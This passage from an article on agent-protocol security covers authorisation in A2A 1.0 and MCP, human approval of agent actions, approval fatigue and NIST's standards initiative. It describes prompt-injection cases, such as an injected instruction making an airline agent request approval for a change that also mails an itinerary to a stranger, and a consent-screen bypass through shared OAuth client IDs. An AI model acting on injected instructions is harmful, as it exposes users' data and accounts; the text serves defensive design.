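A2A 1.0 requires a service to authenticate every request against its declared login requirements and to check that the caller is allowed to perform each operation. When a caller asks for a list of tasks, the service must return only those the caller can access. It must run the permission check before any database query that could reveal whether someone else's task exists. Ghumare recommends returning the same error for a task that doesn't exist and one the caller isn't allowed to see, since different errors would let an attacker find valid task IDs.

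The protocol leaves the airline to decide what each caller may do. An agent card can list the permissions that each skill requires, but a message has no field for the skill the caller wants, so the airline's agent has to infer it from the text. As AGNTCY points out, this means that software checking messages between A2A agents has no operation name to compare with its rules. The airline can make that comparison only after the model has produced a `change_booking` call.

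AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the caller declares the operation and the booking in separate fields. An injection in the assistant could falsify these fields, so the airline should use them only to narrow the caller's existing permissions. If the assistant declares a flight change and the airline's model then tries to cancel the booking, software can block the cancellation. If the assistant declares a cancellation that its token doesn't permit, the declaration should have no effect.

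### Asking a person to approve an action

Suppose every morning flight on Friday costs at least £75 extra. The token allows only £60, so the airline's agent needs new permission. A2A 1.0 has a task state for this, "authorisation required":

1. The airline's agent sets the task to that state and attaches a written explanation.
2. The assistant can refuse, negotiate or ask the passenger. If it is working for the planning agent, it can put its own task in the same state and pass the request up the chain.
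3. The passenger approves on the airline's page.
4. The airline's authorisation server sends the new credential directly to the agent that needs it. If the credential travelled through the chain instead, every agent along the way could read it.

A2A doesn't define what the approval covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. According to AGNTCY, the working draft of the specification adds that the change of state grants nothing by itself, and that agents must not assume an approval covers later messages in the same task. MCP servers can also ask for confirmation during a call. According to the Model Context Protocol's announcement of the July revision, the database company Supabase plans to ask for confirmation this way before creating a project that costs money or running a query that would delete data.

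Approval fails if the explanation is misleading. The airline's agent may have read an injected instruction before writing its request, and each agent in the chain can reword it. A passenger who reads "Please confirm your flight change" might approve a change that also sends the itinerary to a stranger. The approval screen should therefore show values that ordinary software has taken from the exact call:

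```
Change booking QX7T4M to flight NA214
Friday 11 December, 07:10
Extra cost: £75.00
Send itinerary to: address on file
```

The software then has to execute exactly that call. Dongol's examples showed that if a user approves only the next use of a tool, an injected call can use that approval first. AGNTCY's service sends a notification that shows the caller, the service and the tool, but the passenger also needs to see the flight, the price and the recipient. AGNTCY recommends showing the original goal next to the proposed action, because the user can't judge by either one alone. This would help the passenger notice that an email to a stranger has nothing to do with moving a flight.

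Frequent approval requests give the passenger little reason to stay careful, because approving without reading is nearly always the right choice. If an assistant asks for approval 20 times a day and one request in 2,000 is malicious, the passenger sees a malicious one about every 100 days. Limited tokens can reduce the number of requests. Once the passenger has approved a change of up to £60, the assistant needs further approval for the £75 flight but not for a £55 one.

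An earlier approval can also let an attacker bypass the consent screen. Some MCP servers connect many clients to another company's API under a single shared client ID. After a user approves access once, the other company may store a cookie in the user's browser and skip the consent screen next time. An attacker can then register a new client with the MCP server and send the user a link. If the user opens it, the cookie causes the consent screen to be skipped, and the attacker receives a code that gives access to the user's account. MCP requires such servers to ask for consent separately for each client, and to show the client's name and the permissions it requests.

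### NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry standards, open protocols and research on agent security and identity. It began with consultations. A request for information on agent security, which Perplexity answered with the document discussed earlier, closed in March. A concept paper on how existing identity standards such as OAuth could apply to AI agents was open for comments until April. Neither document sets requirements for developers, and NIST's guidance is generally voluntary for private companies.
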